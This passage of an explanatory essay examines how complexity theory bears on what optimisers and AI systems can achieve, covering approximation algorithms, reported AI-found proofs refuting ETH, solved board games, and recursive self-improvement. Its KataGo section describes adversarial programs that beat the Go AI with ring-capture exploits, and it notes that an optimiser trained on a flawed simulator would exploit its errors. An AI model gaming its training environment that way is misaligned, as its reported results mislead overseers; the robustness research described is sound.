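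Another commenter compared the argument with a familiar mistake about computer programs. No general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, yet anyone can write a program that certainly stops. Similarly, a hard class can contain many easy members, and a designer who is free to choose may need only one. The commenter added that people manage to build operating systems, which also have to meet complicated sets of requirements.

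27chaos replied that it is easier to tell whether an operating system is fast than whether a universe is just. This is a fair worry about specifying the target, but it would remain even if P equalled NP.

The computational part of the worry depends on how the things we value interact. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2024), Jakob Stenseke examined the problems an agent faces in trying to follow consequentialism, which judges acts by their outcomes, or either of two rival theories, one based on duties and the other on character. Stenseke found that most of these problems are intractable in general, whichever theory the agent follows.

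Even so, near-best answers may be easy to find. Suppose a charity has a fixed budget and 100 possible projects, each with a known cost and benefit. Choosing the best set is the bag-packing problem, which is NP-hard. But the charity can discard any project that costs more than the whole budget, then round each remaining benefit down to a multiple of one ten-thousandth of the largest remaining benefit. Rounding 100 benefits loses at most 1 per cent of the largest, and so at most 1 per cent of the best total. Each benefit is now a whole number of units no greater than 10,000, so a computer can list the cheapest way to reach each possible total in about 100 million steps, which takes a fraction of a second.

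This works because the benefits add up. If some projects exclude others, as a dam and a nature reserve in the same valley would, the charity needs a set in which every pair is compatible. This is another form of the mutual-friends problem, for which no fast method can guarantee much in the worst case. Human values surely include both kinds of choice, and nobody knows how complicated the conflicts in the second kind are.

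### What it helps that physics is local

A further reply on LessWrong was that physics is local, in that things mostly affect what is near them, so practical problems have few links per point and a simple layout that a solver can exploit. An objector pointed out that planning a round trip is also local in this sense, and that hard cases do come up in designing circuit boards and chips.

Both are right, because locality helps much more with finding near-best answers than exact ones. One example is a flat grid of switches, where each switch has a target position and each neighbouring pair has a target of either matching or differing. Barahona's result on flat spin glasses in a magnetic field implies that meeting as many of these targets as possible is NP-hard.

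A computer can get close to the best setting by cutting the grid into strips 20 switches wide and ignoring the preferences between strips. It can solve each strip exactly by working along it one switch at a time, storing only the best score so far for each of the 2²⁰ (about a million) settings of the last 20 switches. The cuts can start in 20 different places, and at least one of these choices loses no more than a twentieth of the preferences that the best setting satisfies, so the best of the 20 results is at least 95 per cent as good as the best possible. For a grid of a million switches, trying all 20 takes about 4 × 10¹³ steps, or half a day at a billion steps a second.

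The same method works in principle in three dimensions, but a block 20 switches wide and 20 high requires storing 2⁴⁰⁰ settings, so only narrow blocks are practical. The round trip is also easier to approximate on a flat map with straight-line distances. In 1996 Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell independently found methods that come as close as desired to the shortest such trip.

### The argument against self-improvement

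Another commenter in the same discussion said that if the conjecture held, "one should doubt recursive self-improvement", the idea that an AI could repeatedly redesign itself to become more capable. The commenter argued from the premise that many of the tasks involved, such as designing circuits and managing a computer's memory, are NP-hard.

The commenter saw two gaps in this argument. An exponential method might still be fast at every size that matters, and a near-best design might be easy to find even if the best one isn't. The Unique Games Conjecture seemed to close the second gap. The commenter reasoned that if even a rough guarantee is NP-hard, asking for slightly better answers will probably sharply increase the work at ordinary sizes too, which would partly close the first gap. The commenter weakly expected the conjecture to be false, and noted that physical limits would remain even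 if P equalled NP.

The conjecture that the argument relies on now has a proof, but the conclusion still doesn't follow, because the proof limits only what a fast method can guarantee on every instance. The commenter suspected that average instances are about as hard as the worst ones, but conceded that this was at the edge of their knowledge and that nobody had proved it. How hard average instances are also depends on what "average" means. Random 3-SAT instances with three conditions per switch are usually easy, while those with slightly more than four are the hardest.

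An AI also doesn't need a near-optimal design to improve on itself. If its current circuits achieve half of what is possible, a heuristic that reaches 60 per cent is a large gain, and the theorem doesn't rule that out. The limit would matter more once designs were close to the optimum, but by then there would be less left to gain.

Chaos in the brain might make people harder to manipulate, and another participant noted that computational hardness could do the same. But a manipulator can pick people and situations that are easy to predict.

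### An exponential that wasn't quite exponential

An NP-hardness result does not show how slow the best method must be. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a minimum, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It states that for some number c greater than 1, every method for 3-SAT needs at least cⁿ steps on the worst instances with n switches. The best earlier method took about 1.31ⁿ steps.

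OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis independently. Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that the two companies' models found their proofs on the same day, 16 October 2026. Both companies announced them on 26 October. The new algorithms count all the settings that meet the conditions in

2^O(n log log n / √log n) steps

where O allows for a constant factor in the exponent. The exponent still grows with n, but more slowly than n itself. The next table ignores the constant factor and uses logarithms to base 2.

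| Number of switches, n | New exponent as a share of n |
|---|---|
| 2¹⁶, or 65,536 | 100% |
| 2⁶⁴, or about 2 × 10¹⁹ | 75% |
| 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷ | 50% |
| 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸ | 31% |

The older method's exponent is 39 per cent of n at every size, so even without the constant factor, the new algorithms would not be faster until n had about 169 digits.

The improvement is slow because of how the algorithms work. Anthropic's algorithm turns a 3-SAT instance into a network of K tables, each linked to all the others, and must add up the products of their entries over every combination of values on the links. It rewrites this sum as many simpler sums, some of them subtracted, merges groups of tables, and repeats the process on the result. Each extra level of repetition squares the number of tables and multiplies the exponent by about 0.71. Two extra levels therefore halve the exponent but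 raise K to its fourth power, so the saving grows only as √log n.

Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated how large an instance has to be before the algorithm beats earlier ones. With constant factors included and several improvements to the original method, the number of switches in general 3-SAT must reach about 2 to the power of 8.6 billion, which has 2.6 billion digits. OpenAI's main algorithm needs even more switches before it beats trying every setting. Majdoddin also proved that no refinement of Anthropic's basic plan can beat earlier algorithms below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ switches, so better engineering won't make it useful.

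Impagliazzo told AFP that almost nobody outside the field would notice any immediate consequences (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard, 2026). In the longer French version, Boursorama's *L'hypothèse de leur vie renversée par une IA ?*, he added that the ideas might eventually lead to better tools for analysing data in many sciences. Ryan Williams, an MIT complexity theorist who had long publicly doubted the hypothesis, felt vindicated.

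### What survives the refutation

Researchers had used ETH to derive minimum running times for hundreds of other problems. One of them, Daniel Lokshtanov, told WIRED that about 50 of his papers might become irrelevant, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*. The damage now looks much smaller. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that most of the results need only a slight change if researchers replace ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. The new algorithms don't contradict this hypothesis, which is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1.

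For the shortest round trip through n points on a flat map, ETH implied that the exponent in the running time had to grow at least as fast as √n, which is 100 for 10,000 points. The older hypothesis rules out n^0.49, which is 91, and every smaller power. The difference would not matter to anyone planning a route. The flat map makes the problem much easier, since a problem without that structure could have an exponent close to n, or 10,000.

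The refutation gives methods slightly faster than exponential for vertex cover and many related problems. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains why it doesn't do so for some others, such as those that require the chosen points to form a connected network. The natural way to express that condition in 3-SAT is to assign each point a neighbour that leads back to a common root, and specifying one of n points takes about log n switches. The translation therefore multiplies the number of switches by about log n, while the new algorithms divide the exponent by less than √log n, which is too little to offset the increase.

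### Permanents and workshop plans

The proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which both companies published on 23 November, centre on the permanent. Suppose a manager draws a grid with a row for each worker and a column for each job, and writes 1 where a worker can do a job and 0 elsewhere. The grid's permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a different job. For a two-by-two grid with a and b in the top row and c and d below, it is ad + bc.

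The determinant, which engineers use to solve systems of equations, differs from the permanent only in its signs. For the same grid, it is ad − bc. The minus signs let a computer combine rows without changing the answer, so a 30-by-30 determinant takes about 9,000 multiplications. The best known methods for a permanent of that size take about 30 billion steps. The new theorem shows that some gap of this kind is unavoidable for methods that only add and multiply. kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи* reports that Anthropic's version also covers methods that only approximate the formula.

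An optimiser rarely needs such a formula. A manager who wants one way to fill the jobs can find it quickly without counting all the possible ways. Eurasia Review makes the same point about the Swedish map. If each road had its own symbol, multiplying the symbols along each possible tour and adding up the products would give a formula of the kind the theorem covers. A program looking for one short tour never has to write that formula down.

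OpenAI proved a more exact limit in the same week. Multiplying two n × n grids of numbers in the usual way takes about n³ steps. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that the lowest possible power of n is exactly 2.25, which means OpenAI has a method that reaches it and a proof that no method can do better. The method isn't yet faster at any size people use.

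Linear programming gained a better guarantee the next day. Suppose a workshop earns 50 euros from a table and 30 from a chair. A table takes four planks and a chair takes two, and each takes three hours to make. The workshop has 40 planks and 36 hours. On a graph, the possible plans fill a shape with straight edges, and one of its corners always has the highest profit. Here that corner is eight tables and four chairs, which earn 520 euros. With thousands of products, there are too many corners to check one by one.

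Fast methods for this problem have existed since 1979, but the number of arithmetic steps they need can grow with the number of digits in the prices and quantities. Sophie Huiberts, who studies such methods, describes OpenAI's solution in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026). The new algorithm is strongly polynomial, meaning its number of steps depends only on the number of products and limits. Planners had already solved huge instances, including those behind the lower bounds for the Swedish tour, so the gain is theoretical for now.

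The most popular method, the simplex algorithm, moves from corner to corner along the edges. OpenAI also showed that in some high-dimensional shapes, even the shortest path between two corners takes more steps than any fixed power of the problem's size. So no rule for choosing the next corner can make the simplex algorithm fast in every case, although it is usually fast in practice.

### How well experts had guessed the limits

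The results of late 2026 confirmed some hardness assumptions and refuted another. Unique Games turned out to be true, although it had looked like the assumption most likely to fail. Hundreds of papers had relied on ETH, which turned out to be false. VP and VNP differ, as most researchers had expected. Expert opinion was therefore only a rough guide to which assumptions were true, and it would be unwise to base a forecast about superintelligence on any hardness assumption that still lacks a proof.

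Being wrong about ETH changed the exponent by an amount nobody could detect at any realistic size, so 3-SAT remained as hard in practice as before. The proof about Unique Games sets a firm limit only on guarantees that cover every instance, and the hard networks it constructs are translations of hard 3-SAT instances. A town's street map doesn't come from such a translation, so a planner with a good heuristic may well find a set of cameras much smaller than twice the minimum.

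## Chess and Go: unbeatable in practice, imperfect in principle

To win at chess, a player only has to make fewer serious mistakes than the opponent, which is much easier than playing perfectly. Schaeffer and Lake (1996), in *Solving the Game of Checkers*, distinguish three senses in which a program can solve a game. It solves the game publicly if people say it has, as they did when Arthur Samuel's checkers program beat a self-proclaimed master in 1962. It solves the game practically if it becomes the best player in the world, and provably if someone shows that it never makes a losing mistake. Programs have solved chess and Go practically but not provably.

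### Perfect play on a growing board

To study how hard chess is, theorists let the board grow to n × n squares, with one king on each side and more of the other pieces. The problem is to decide whether White can force a win from a given position. In *Computing a perfect strategy for nxn chess requires time exponential in n* (1981), Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that this problem is EXPTIME-complete. EXPTIME is the class of problems solvable in 2 to the power of nᶜ steps, for some fixed c, and a complete problem is one of the hardest in its class. John Robson proved the same for Go in 1983, strengthening an earlier hardness result by Lichtenstein and Sipser (1980).

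Unlike an NP-hardness result, this result rules out a fast method whether or not P equals NP, because some problems in EXPTIME are provably outside P. The proof uses a program that reads the text of any other program, runs it on an input containing that text, and then gives the opposite answer. An exponential number of steps is enough to do this for every fast program, at least on long inputs. No fast program can solve the same problem, because it would have to give the opposite of its own answer.

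The theorem about chess depends on games that can last an exponential number of moves. In tournaments, a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. A similar rule on the larger boards would keep games much shorter, and nobody has proved that the problem would still be outside P.

A huge number of possible moves doesn't necessarily make a game hard. Fraenkel gives the example of nim, in which players take turns removing any number of objects from one pile, and whoever takes the last object wins. With 100 piles of up to a billion objects each, there are about 10⁹⁰⁰ positions, yet perfect play takes only simple arithmetic. The player writes each pile as a sum of different powers of two and makes a move that leaves every power appearing an even number of times. Piles of 3, 4 and 5 are 2 + 1, 4 and 4 + 1, so only the 2 appears an odd number of times.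 Taking two objects from the first pile removes that 2, and the player can then win by repeating the method each turn.

Strictly, none of these theorems applies to ordinary chess, because an 8 × 8 board has a finite number of positions. A program could play perfectly by looking up the best move for each position in a table, but the table would be impractically large. Chess has between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰ positions. If each entry took one atom, packed as densely as in quartz, the table's volume would be between 125 cubic kilometres and slightly more than that of the Earth. A table for Go would need far more atoms than the observable universe contains.

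### Checkers and Othello

A proof of perfect play can skip most of a game's positions. If each player always has eight possible moves and a game lasts ten turns, five for each player, there are about a billion possible games. But proving that one player can avoid losing requires finding only one good reply to each of the opponent's moves, which leaves 8⁵, or 32,768, games to check. A good heuristic helps by suggesting the right reply first.

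*Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) used this method to prove that checkers is a draw. The project began in 1989, stopped for several years when the computation proved too large, and resumed in 2001 with much faster computers. The team worked backwards from the end of the game to find the result of perfect play for all 39 trillion positions with at most ten pieces. They also searched forwards from the start, examining about 10¹⁴ positions, until every line of play needed for the proof reached a position with a known result. An average of 50 computers ran continuously in the final year.

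Othello has about 20 million times as many positions as checkers. In *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) used a modified version of a strong existing program to prove that Othello is also a draw. The program first estimated the values of nearly three million early-game positions. Takizawa then chose 2,587 whose values, if correct, would prove a draw, and confirmed all of those values. At the reported search speed, the work would have taken a single 3-gigahertz processor core about 1,300 years.

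| Game | Possible positions | Positions searched for the proof | Result of perfect play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 5 × 10²⁰ | about 10¹⁴ | Draw |
| Othello | 10²⁸ | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | Draw |
| Chess | 10⁴⁰ to 10⁵⁰ | – | Unknown |
| Go | about 10¹⁷⁰ | – | Unknown |

These are weak solutions, which give a strategy from the starting position. A strong solution gives the correct result for every position that can arise. *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025) reports one for a smaller version of 2048, a single-player number puzzle. David Wu, creator of the leading open-source Go program, KataGo, says in an interview with Go Magic (*David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*) that proofs for Go cover only boards up to 5 × 5, or possibly 5 × 6, compared with the standard 19 × 19.

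Perfect play doesn't always produce the most wins. Takizawa's program never loses, but it may still only draw after an opponent blunders. It could finish a tournament behind an imperfect program that beats all the weaker players. *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024) proposes a stricter standard, which requires a program to have the correct result for every position that can arise while at least one side plays perfectly, so that it could exploit any mistake.

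### Winning without a solution

Wu's program, KataGo, combines a neural network with a selective search. The network estimates which moves are promising and how likely each player is to win. The search tries out the promising moves and uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions, which gives better estimates than the network's initial ones. KataGo trains by playing huge numbers of games against itself, and the network learns to predict the moves that the search favoured. A better network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

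Searching only the moves that a neural network favours avoids nearly all of the game tree. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*, KataGo can consider 26,000 variations in 20 seconds. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, so looking just two turns ahead already gives 62,500 variations. A search that tries only three moves each turn can look nine turns ahead by considering fewer than 20,000 variations. But it will miss the best move whenever the network wrongly dismisses it.

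We know that the best chess programs are also imperfect because each new version beats the last. Stockfish 19, from 2026, gains up to 44 Elo rating points over version 18, according to its developers, which means scoring about 56 per cent against it. Stockfish 18 had made a similar gain over version 17. In testing, the two versions play each opening twice, swapping colours for the second game. A perfect player would never lose such a pair of games, since it would get at least the result that perfect play guarantees from each side. In these tests, version 18 lost more than three times as many pairs as it won.

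The technologist Nathan Myhrvold argued that some mathematical problems will always be too hard for computers, so people who work on them will not run out of work. *Complexity no Bar to AI* replies that chess and Go are hard in this sense, yet programs already play them better than people do. The same argument applies to superintelligence, since an AI competing with people would need only better heuristics than theirs.

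The size of the advantage is less clear. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1, but only with a head start of two stones, worth about 18 points. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that Shin had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during Shin's turns. IBTimes Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* (2026) reports that Shin, before the match, called it "currently impossible" to beat AI without a head start. Some analysts had thought the head start might need to be as large as six stones.

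Shin told The Korea Times that KataGo takes no desperate risks when it is behind (*Humans strike back*, 2026). A program trained against itself probably chooses moves that work against good replies, so it would seldom set traps that only a weaker player would fall into. Shin was still not confident of beating it consistently with a two-stone handicap.

### An opponent trained to beat one program

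Shin won by playing Go extremely well. A much weaker player can beat KataGo without any head start by exploiting a particular flaw.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program to play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves. When planning ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies, but it could not see the network's internal settings. It played early, weak versions of KataGo first and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

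A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass early, while the adversary was ahead on points. The adversary won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo used its network without search. After the researchers added a rule against passing too soon, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

They then trained a new adversary against the repaired program, using about 14 per cent as much computation as KataGo's training. The adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured it. The adversary won 97 per cent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, which is enough for KataGo to play far better than any human. With ten million positions per move, which can take more than an hour on a powerful home computer, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of games. KataGo's estimated chance of winning often stayed above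 99 per cent until one move before the capture.

The adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, who lose to KataGo, as in rock-paper-scissors.

People can learn the strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without a computer's help. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. The same method beat several other leading Go programs.

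According to Wu, the network relies on shortcuts that fail for rings. A group of stones is safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, because the opponent can't fill both at once. Players usually judge whether an eye is real by looking at the points diagonally next to it. In a ring, an eye that looks false by this test can be real. Rings are rare in ordinary games, so the network trained on few examples and applies what it learned from other shapes. People usually understand the exception once someone explains it.

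### Attempts to repair KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its practice games from positions with rings. The new versions defended well against the original adversary. But after further training, the adversary won 47 per cent of games against one of them, using a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. In the second, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the third, they built a new Go program with a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board more directly. They then trained new adversaries against each program. The table also includes one result from their website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, for the December 2023 version at its higher search setting.

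| Program under attack | Positions examined per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo before any defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo trained on rings, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same version | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo with more such training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

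More search usually made the program harder to beat. One new adversary won 81 per cent of games against the nine-round version when that version searched 512 positions a move, but only 4 per cent when it searched 4,096. The defences also increased the computation needed to find successful attacks. Even so, the adversary that won 42 per cent of games against the nine-round version needed only about a quarter of the computation used to train that version.

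Most of the reliable attacks still used rings, in shapes a person would find no harder to handle than the original. Another adversary exploited a different flaw, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. This adversary won 91 per cent of games at 512 positions a move.

A 2025 design by Ju, Wu and colleagues, described in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, resists the original attack better. It alternates transformer layers with the more usual kind, which process small areas of the board. On 24 recorded games from the original adversary, this reduced the estimated chance of a successful attack from 70 to 24 per cent. The earlier defences also worked against old attacks, so training a new adversary against this design would be a stronger test.

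KataGo gained transformer networks in 2026. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports in its announcement *Transformers are here* that these networks misread complicated fights less often. However, the transformer that Tseng's team built lost most of its games to a ring attack. Wu says that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, but that nobody knows how to make a network reliable on all of them.

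Whether KataGo wins reliably therefore depends on its opponent. It wins almost every game against ordinary opponents, including the best in the world, when neither side has a head start. But its average win rate is a poor guide to how it will do against an opponent that has searched for its mistakes, because that opponent can steer each game towards a rare position where KataGo fails. Takizawa's Othello program has no such weakness, because the proof covers every move an opponent could make.

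### How far the games resemble the world

Board games suit this kind of learning unusually well because their rules are exact, so a computer can simulate practice games exactly. Training the KataGo network that Wang's team attacked took the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single graphics processor, but nobody had to build anything or wait for an experiment. An optimiser trying to invent a diamond assembler has no such simulator, and if it trained on an inaccurate one, it would learn to exploit the errors.

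Both players can also see the whole board, whereas an optimiser in the world often has to act on incomplete measurements. Programs have beaten professional poker players, so hidden information alone doesn't rule out superhuman play. But a poker program knows which cards are in the deck and how the betting works, while someone designing a new material may not know which impurities matter.

Other real-world conditions are easier for an AI. The adversary trained against a fixed copy of KataGo, an advantage few real opponents would have against an AI whose developers kept it private and updated it after each defeat. Privacy is only a partial defence, though, because Pelrine needed only game records to learn the attack, and the attack also worked on programs the team had not trained against. Many targets involve no opponent. Nobody chooses boulders to exploit a weakness in the software of ETH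 Zurich's excavator, so its average performance predicts how well it will build its next wall much better than KataGo's predicts the result of a game against Pelrine.

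## An AI that designs its successor

KataGo improves by training on games that its own earlier versions played. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that AI design could form a similar loop. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that beat people at every intellectual task could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and writers now call the process recursive self-improvement. The limits of this process matter for every other hard target, because an optimiser that can't reach a target could first try to build a better optimiser.

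Several sceptics have argued that complexity theory would stop this process or slow it to a crawl.

### Walsh's case against runaway growth

The computer scientist Toby Walsh expected AI to overtake people within 30 or 40 years, but doubted that it would then improve itself exponentially. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) gives six reasons, one of which is computational complexity. Even if a machine's performance grows exponentially, it can't keep up with a problem whose difficulty grows faster than that. No amount of growth lets a machine solve an undecidable problem, such as telling whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

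Walsh accepts that much of complexity theory concerns the worst case and that AI programs mostly rely on heuristics. But heuristics have limits too, and Walsh expects that even a superhuman AI will be unable to solve some classes of problem approximately. The Unique Games proof later confirmed this for many problems, but only when the quality of the approximation must be guaranteed for every instance.

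Walsh also argues that doing a task well differs from getting better at learning. By 2016 deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, but the resulting speech recognisers had not helped to improve deep learning, which people had to do themselves. This was a fair description of AI at the time, but AI systems now do a growing share of AI research.

Walsh also expects diminishing returns. If an AI starts with an intelligence of 1 and gains 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on, its intelligence rises to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, but never reaches 2, however many times it improves itself. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that shrinking gains can still add up without limit. Gains of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on take the total past 2 after three rounds, and eventually past any number.

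With those gains, however, the AI needs more than 12,000 rounds to reach ten times its original intelligence, which would take about a thousand years at one round a month. Reaching a hundred times would take more than 10⁴³ rounds. So the two kinds of series can be hard to tell apart in practice, and the AI's progress depends on how fast the gains shrink and how long each round takes.

Yampolskiy points out that an AI doesn't have to solve undecidable problems to count as superintelligent. In the same reply, he adds that quantum computers, or a kind of computer not yet invented, would avoid most complexity limits. This second claim is much less convincing, because nobody knows a fast quantum method for NP-hard problems, and Grover's search only reduces the number of steps to its square root.

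### Hard problems in building an AI

An AI designing its successor would face NP-hard problems. One is placing a chip's components to keep the wires between them as short as possible. There are about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ ways to arrange 100 components on 100 sites. Another is training a neural network. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that it is NP-hard to find settings that fit a given set of examples exactly, even for a network of three artificial neurons.

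Yet companies routinely train networks with many billions of adjustable settings. Nobody chooses the training data to make the task as hard as possible, and the network doesn't have to fit every example. A small change to a setting also usually causes a small change in the network's errors, so a computer can work out how to adjust the settings to reduce the errors, and do so in many small steps.

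Max H, who wrote *10 quick takes about AGI*, was asked whether the explosion in the number of possible designs might limit intelligence. Max H replied that people design engines and processors, even though nobody could produce either by trying designs blindly. Someone guessing in advance whether a modern processor was possible without an intractable amount of trial and error might well have guessed wrong.

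### Is finding an AI program itself intractable?

*Computation complexity of AGI design*, posted online in February 2015, is about designing an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can handle roughly as wide a range of problems as a person. If a formula scores every program by how well it does across many kinds of problem, designing an AGI means finding a program with a high score. The post conjectures that the work of finding the best program grows exponentially with the program's length. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible programs of only 1,000 bits.

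Under the conjecture, a finished AGI could run quickly, but finding its program would be hard. According to the post, good programs probably have no short, fast recipe that produces them. The post's measure is Levin complexity. Each recipe that outputs a program has a total, which is its length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time, and the program's Levin complexity is the lowest such total. A 30-bit recipe that runs for 2³⁰ steps, or about a billion, would give a total of 60 bits.

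The post argues that evolution's success in producing human intelligence with limited resources does not refute this, because evolution was extraordinarily lucky. In an infinite universe even very unlikely events happen somewhere, and only planets where intelligence evolved have inhabitants who can ask how it arose. On this view, intelligence has an easy part, which natural selection could improve gradually, and a hard part, which appeared by chance in a chimpanzee-like ancestor. People could then build a superhuman mind only by copying the hard part from the brain and improving the easy part.

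Readers raised several objections. An exponential search might still be manageable at the human level, which the post's author accepted. Complex things are also not always hard to produce. A long string of coin flips almost certainly has no short recipe, yet anyone can produce such a string by flipping a coin. Producing a particular string is hard, but an AI designer needs only a program that works. Brute force is the best method only if a bad program gives no clue about where to find a better one, which is not true of neural networks.

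Events since 2015 also count against the argument. AI systems now prove major theorems and write most of Anthropic's code, and nobody copied part of a brain to build them. A defender could reply that these systems may have learned the hard part indirectly, from an enormous amount of human writing. If so, the hard part is far easier to copy than the post said, which was that copying it would take a government project on the scale of the Moon landings.

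### From hard problems to weak AIs

The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, sets out the assumptions someone needs in order to get from complexity theory to the conclusion that AI will change little:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces are NP-hard or worse.
2. Anyone can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
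4. Solving slightly larger ones brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

Ways around the assumption that tasks are hard include accepting near-best answers and changing the problem. In one of the essay's examples, researchers found the shortest round trip through 85,900 places. By 2007 they also had a tour of 1.9 million places that was at most 0.05 per cent longer than the shortest possible. In another example, a planning program translated a satellite-scheduling problem into 70 million conditions on nearly 20 million on-off variables, then satisfied them all in under 15 seconds, not counting the translation.

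The essay also objects that complexity classes ignore how fast a machine is. Two agents may face the same exponential growth while one works a thousand times faster, and the faster one can also acquire more computers. How much this helps depends on the task. A thousandfold advantage adds only ten stops to the delivery van's route, but if the work grows as n³, it raises the limit from 60 items to 600.

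Even a slight advantage can bring a large reward when agents compete. Magnus Carlsen's highest chess rating was about 2882, and the best program of 2016 was rated about 3358. That gap implies that the program would beat him in about 94 per cent of games if none were drawn, and in 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. Advantages also multiply when a job has many stages. An AI that is 10 per cent better at each of ten stages gets 2.6 times as much out of the whole process.

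The essay compares an AI designing its successor with the evolution of brains. A person has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat (86 billion versus 760 million), but the essay suggests that people are not 113 times as clever, so returns to extra neurons probably diminish. Even so, people reshaped the planet and drove many other species to extinction. An AI could also gain an advantage without solving larger problems, because its owner can copy it onto as many computers as are available.

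These replies refute the claim that AI can't have large effects, but they give much less reason to think that an AI could achieve any particular hard objective. A program can beat every human at chess and still be far from perfect play, and an advantage over people doesn't help with a problem that involves no weaker opponent.

### What the complexity class still tells us

The essay goes too far when it concludes that complexity classes offer "little guidance" about what an agent can do. Sorting a list of n items takes about n log n steps, so we can safely predict that computers will be able to sort very long lists. The exact description of a molecule's electrons grows exponentially with the number of electrons, so we can correctly predict that exact calculations will fail on large molecules. There are exceptions in both directions, but the complexity class usually provides a sensible first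 guess. The average difficulty of finding a near-best answer is a better guide when we know it.

AI systems show a similar pattern. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, its charts showed test scores rising by roughly equal amounts each time the model's thinking time was multiplied by the same factor. If each doubling adds 5 points, going from 50 to 80 takes six doublings, or 64 times as much computation, and reaching 90 takes 256 times the original amount. A developer can double the computation a few times quickly, but can't keep doing so for long unless computing gets cheaper.

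A self-improving AI might make computing cheaper, or find a method that achieves more with each computational step. Progress would then speed up only if those gains outweighed the growing amount of computation needed for further improvements.

### A model with two numbers

A simple model makes this comparison exact. Divide progress into equal steps on some scale of capability. Each step takes r times as much research work as the one before, because researchers use up the easy ideas first. Each step also multiplies the speed of research by s, because a better AI can do more of the work. If the first step takes T months, then

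time for step n = T × (r/s)ⁿ⁻¹

The table shows what happens if the first step takes a year and each step needs twice as much work as the last, so that r = 2.

| Gain in speed per step, s | Step 5 | Step 10 | All ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (AI gives no help) | 16 years | 512 years | 1,023 years |
| 1.5 | 3.2 years | 13 years | 50 years |
| 2 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 2.5 | 4.9 months | 1.6 months | 4.5 years |

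Progress speeds up if s is greater than r, holds steady if they are equal, and slows down if s is smaller. When s is 1.5, the AI never stops improving, but each step takes a third longer than the last. The size of the steps doesn't affect the outcome, because doubling each step squares both r and s, and whichever was larger stays larger.

In this model, exponential difficulty alone does not determine whether progress speeds up. If each step takes twice as much work as the last, difficulty grows exponentially, but progress still speeds up when s is 2.5. If the work for step n grows only as a power of n, such as n³, the ratio between one step and the next falls towards 1, so any fixed s above 1 eventually exceeds it. Only work that grows faster than exponentially eventually outpaces every fixed value of s. Predicting whether progress speeds up would therefore require a result from complexity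 theory on how large r is compared with s, and no theorem about chip layouts or round trips provides one.

The writer Ramez Naam reached a more pessimistic conclusion by holding fixed the resources that each AI gets. He supposes that designing an AI with N units of intelligence takes N² units of work. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design one only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes this argument and replies that the AI could do better by copying itself.

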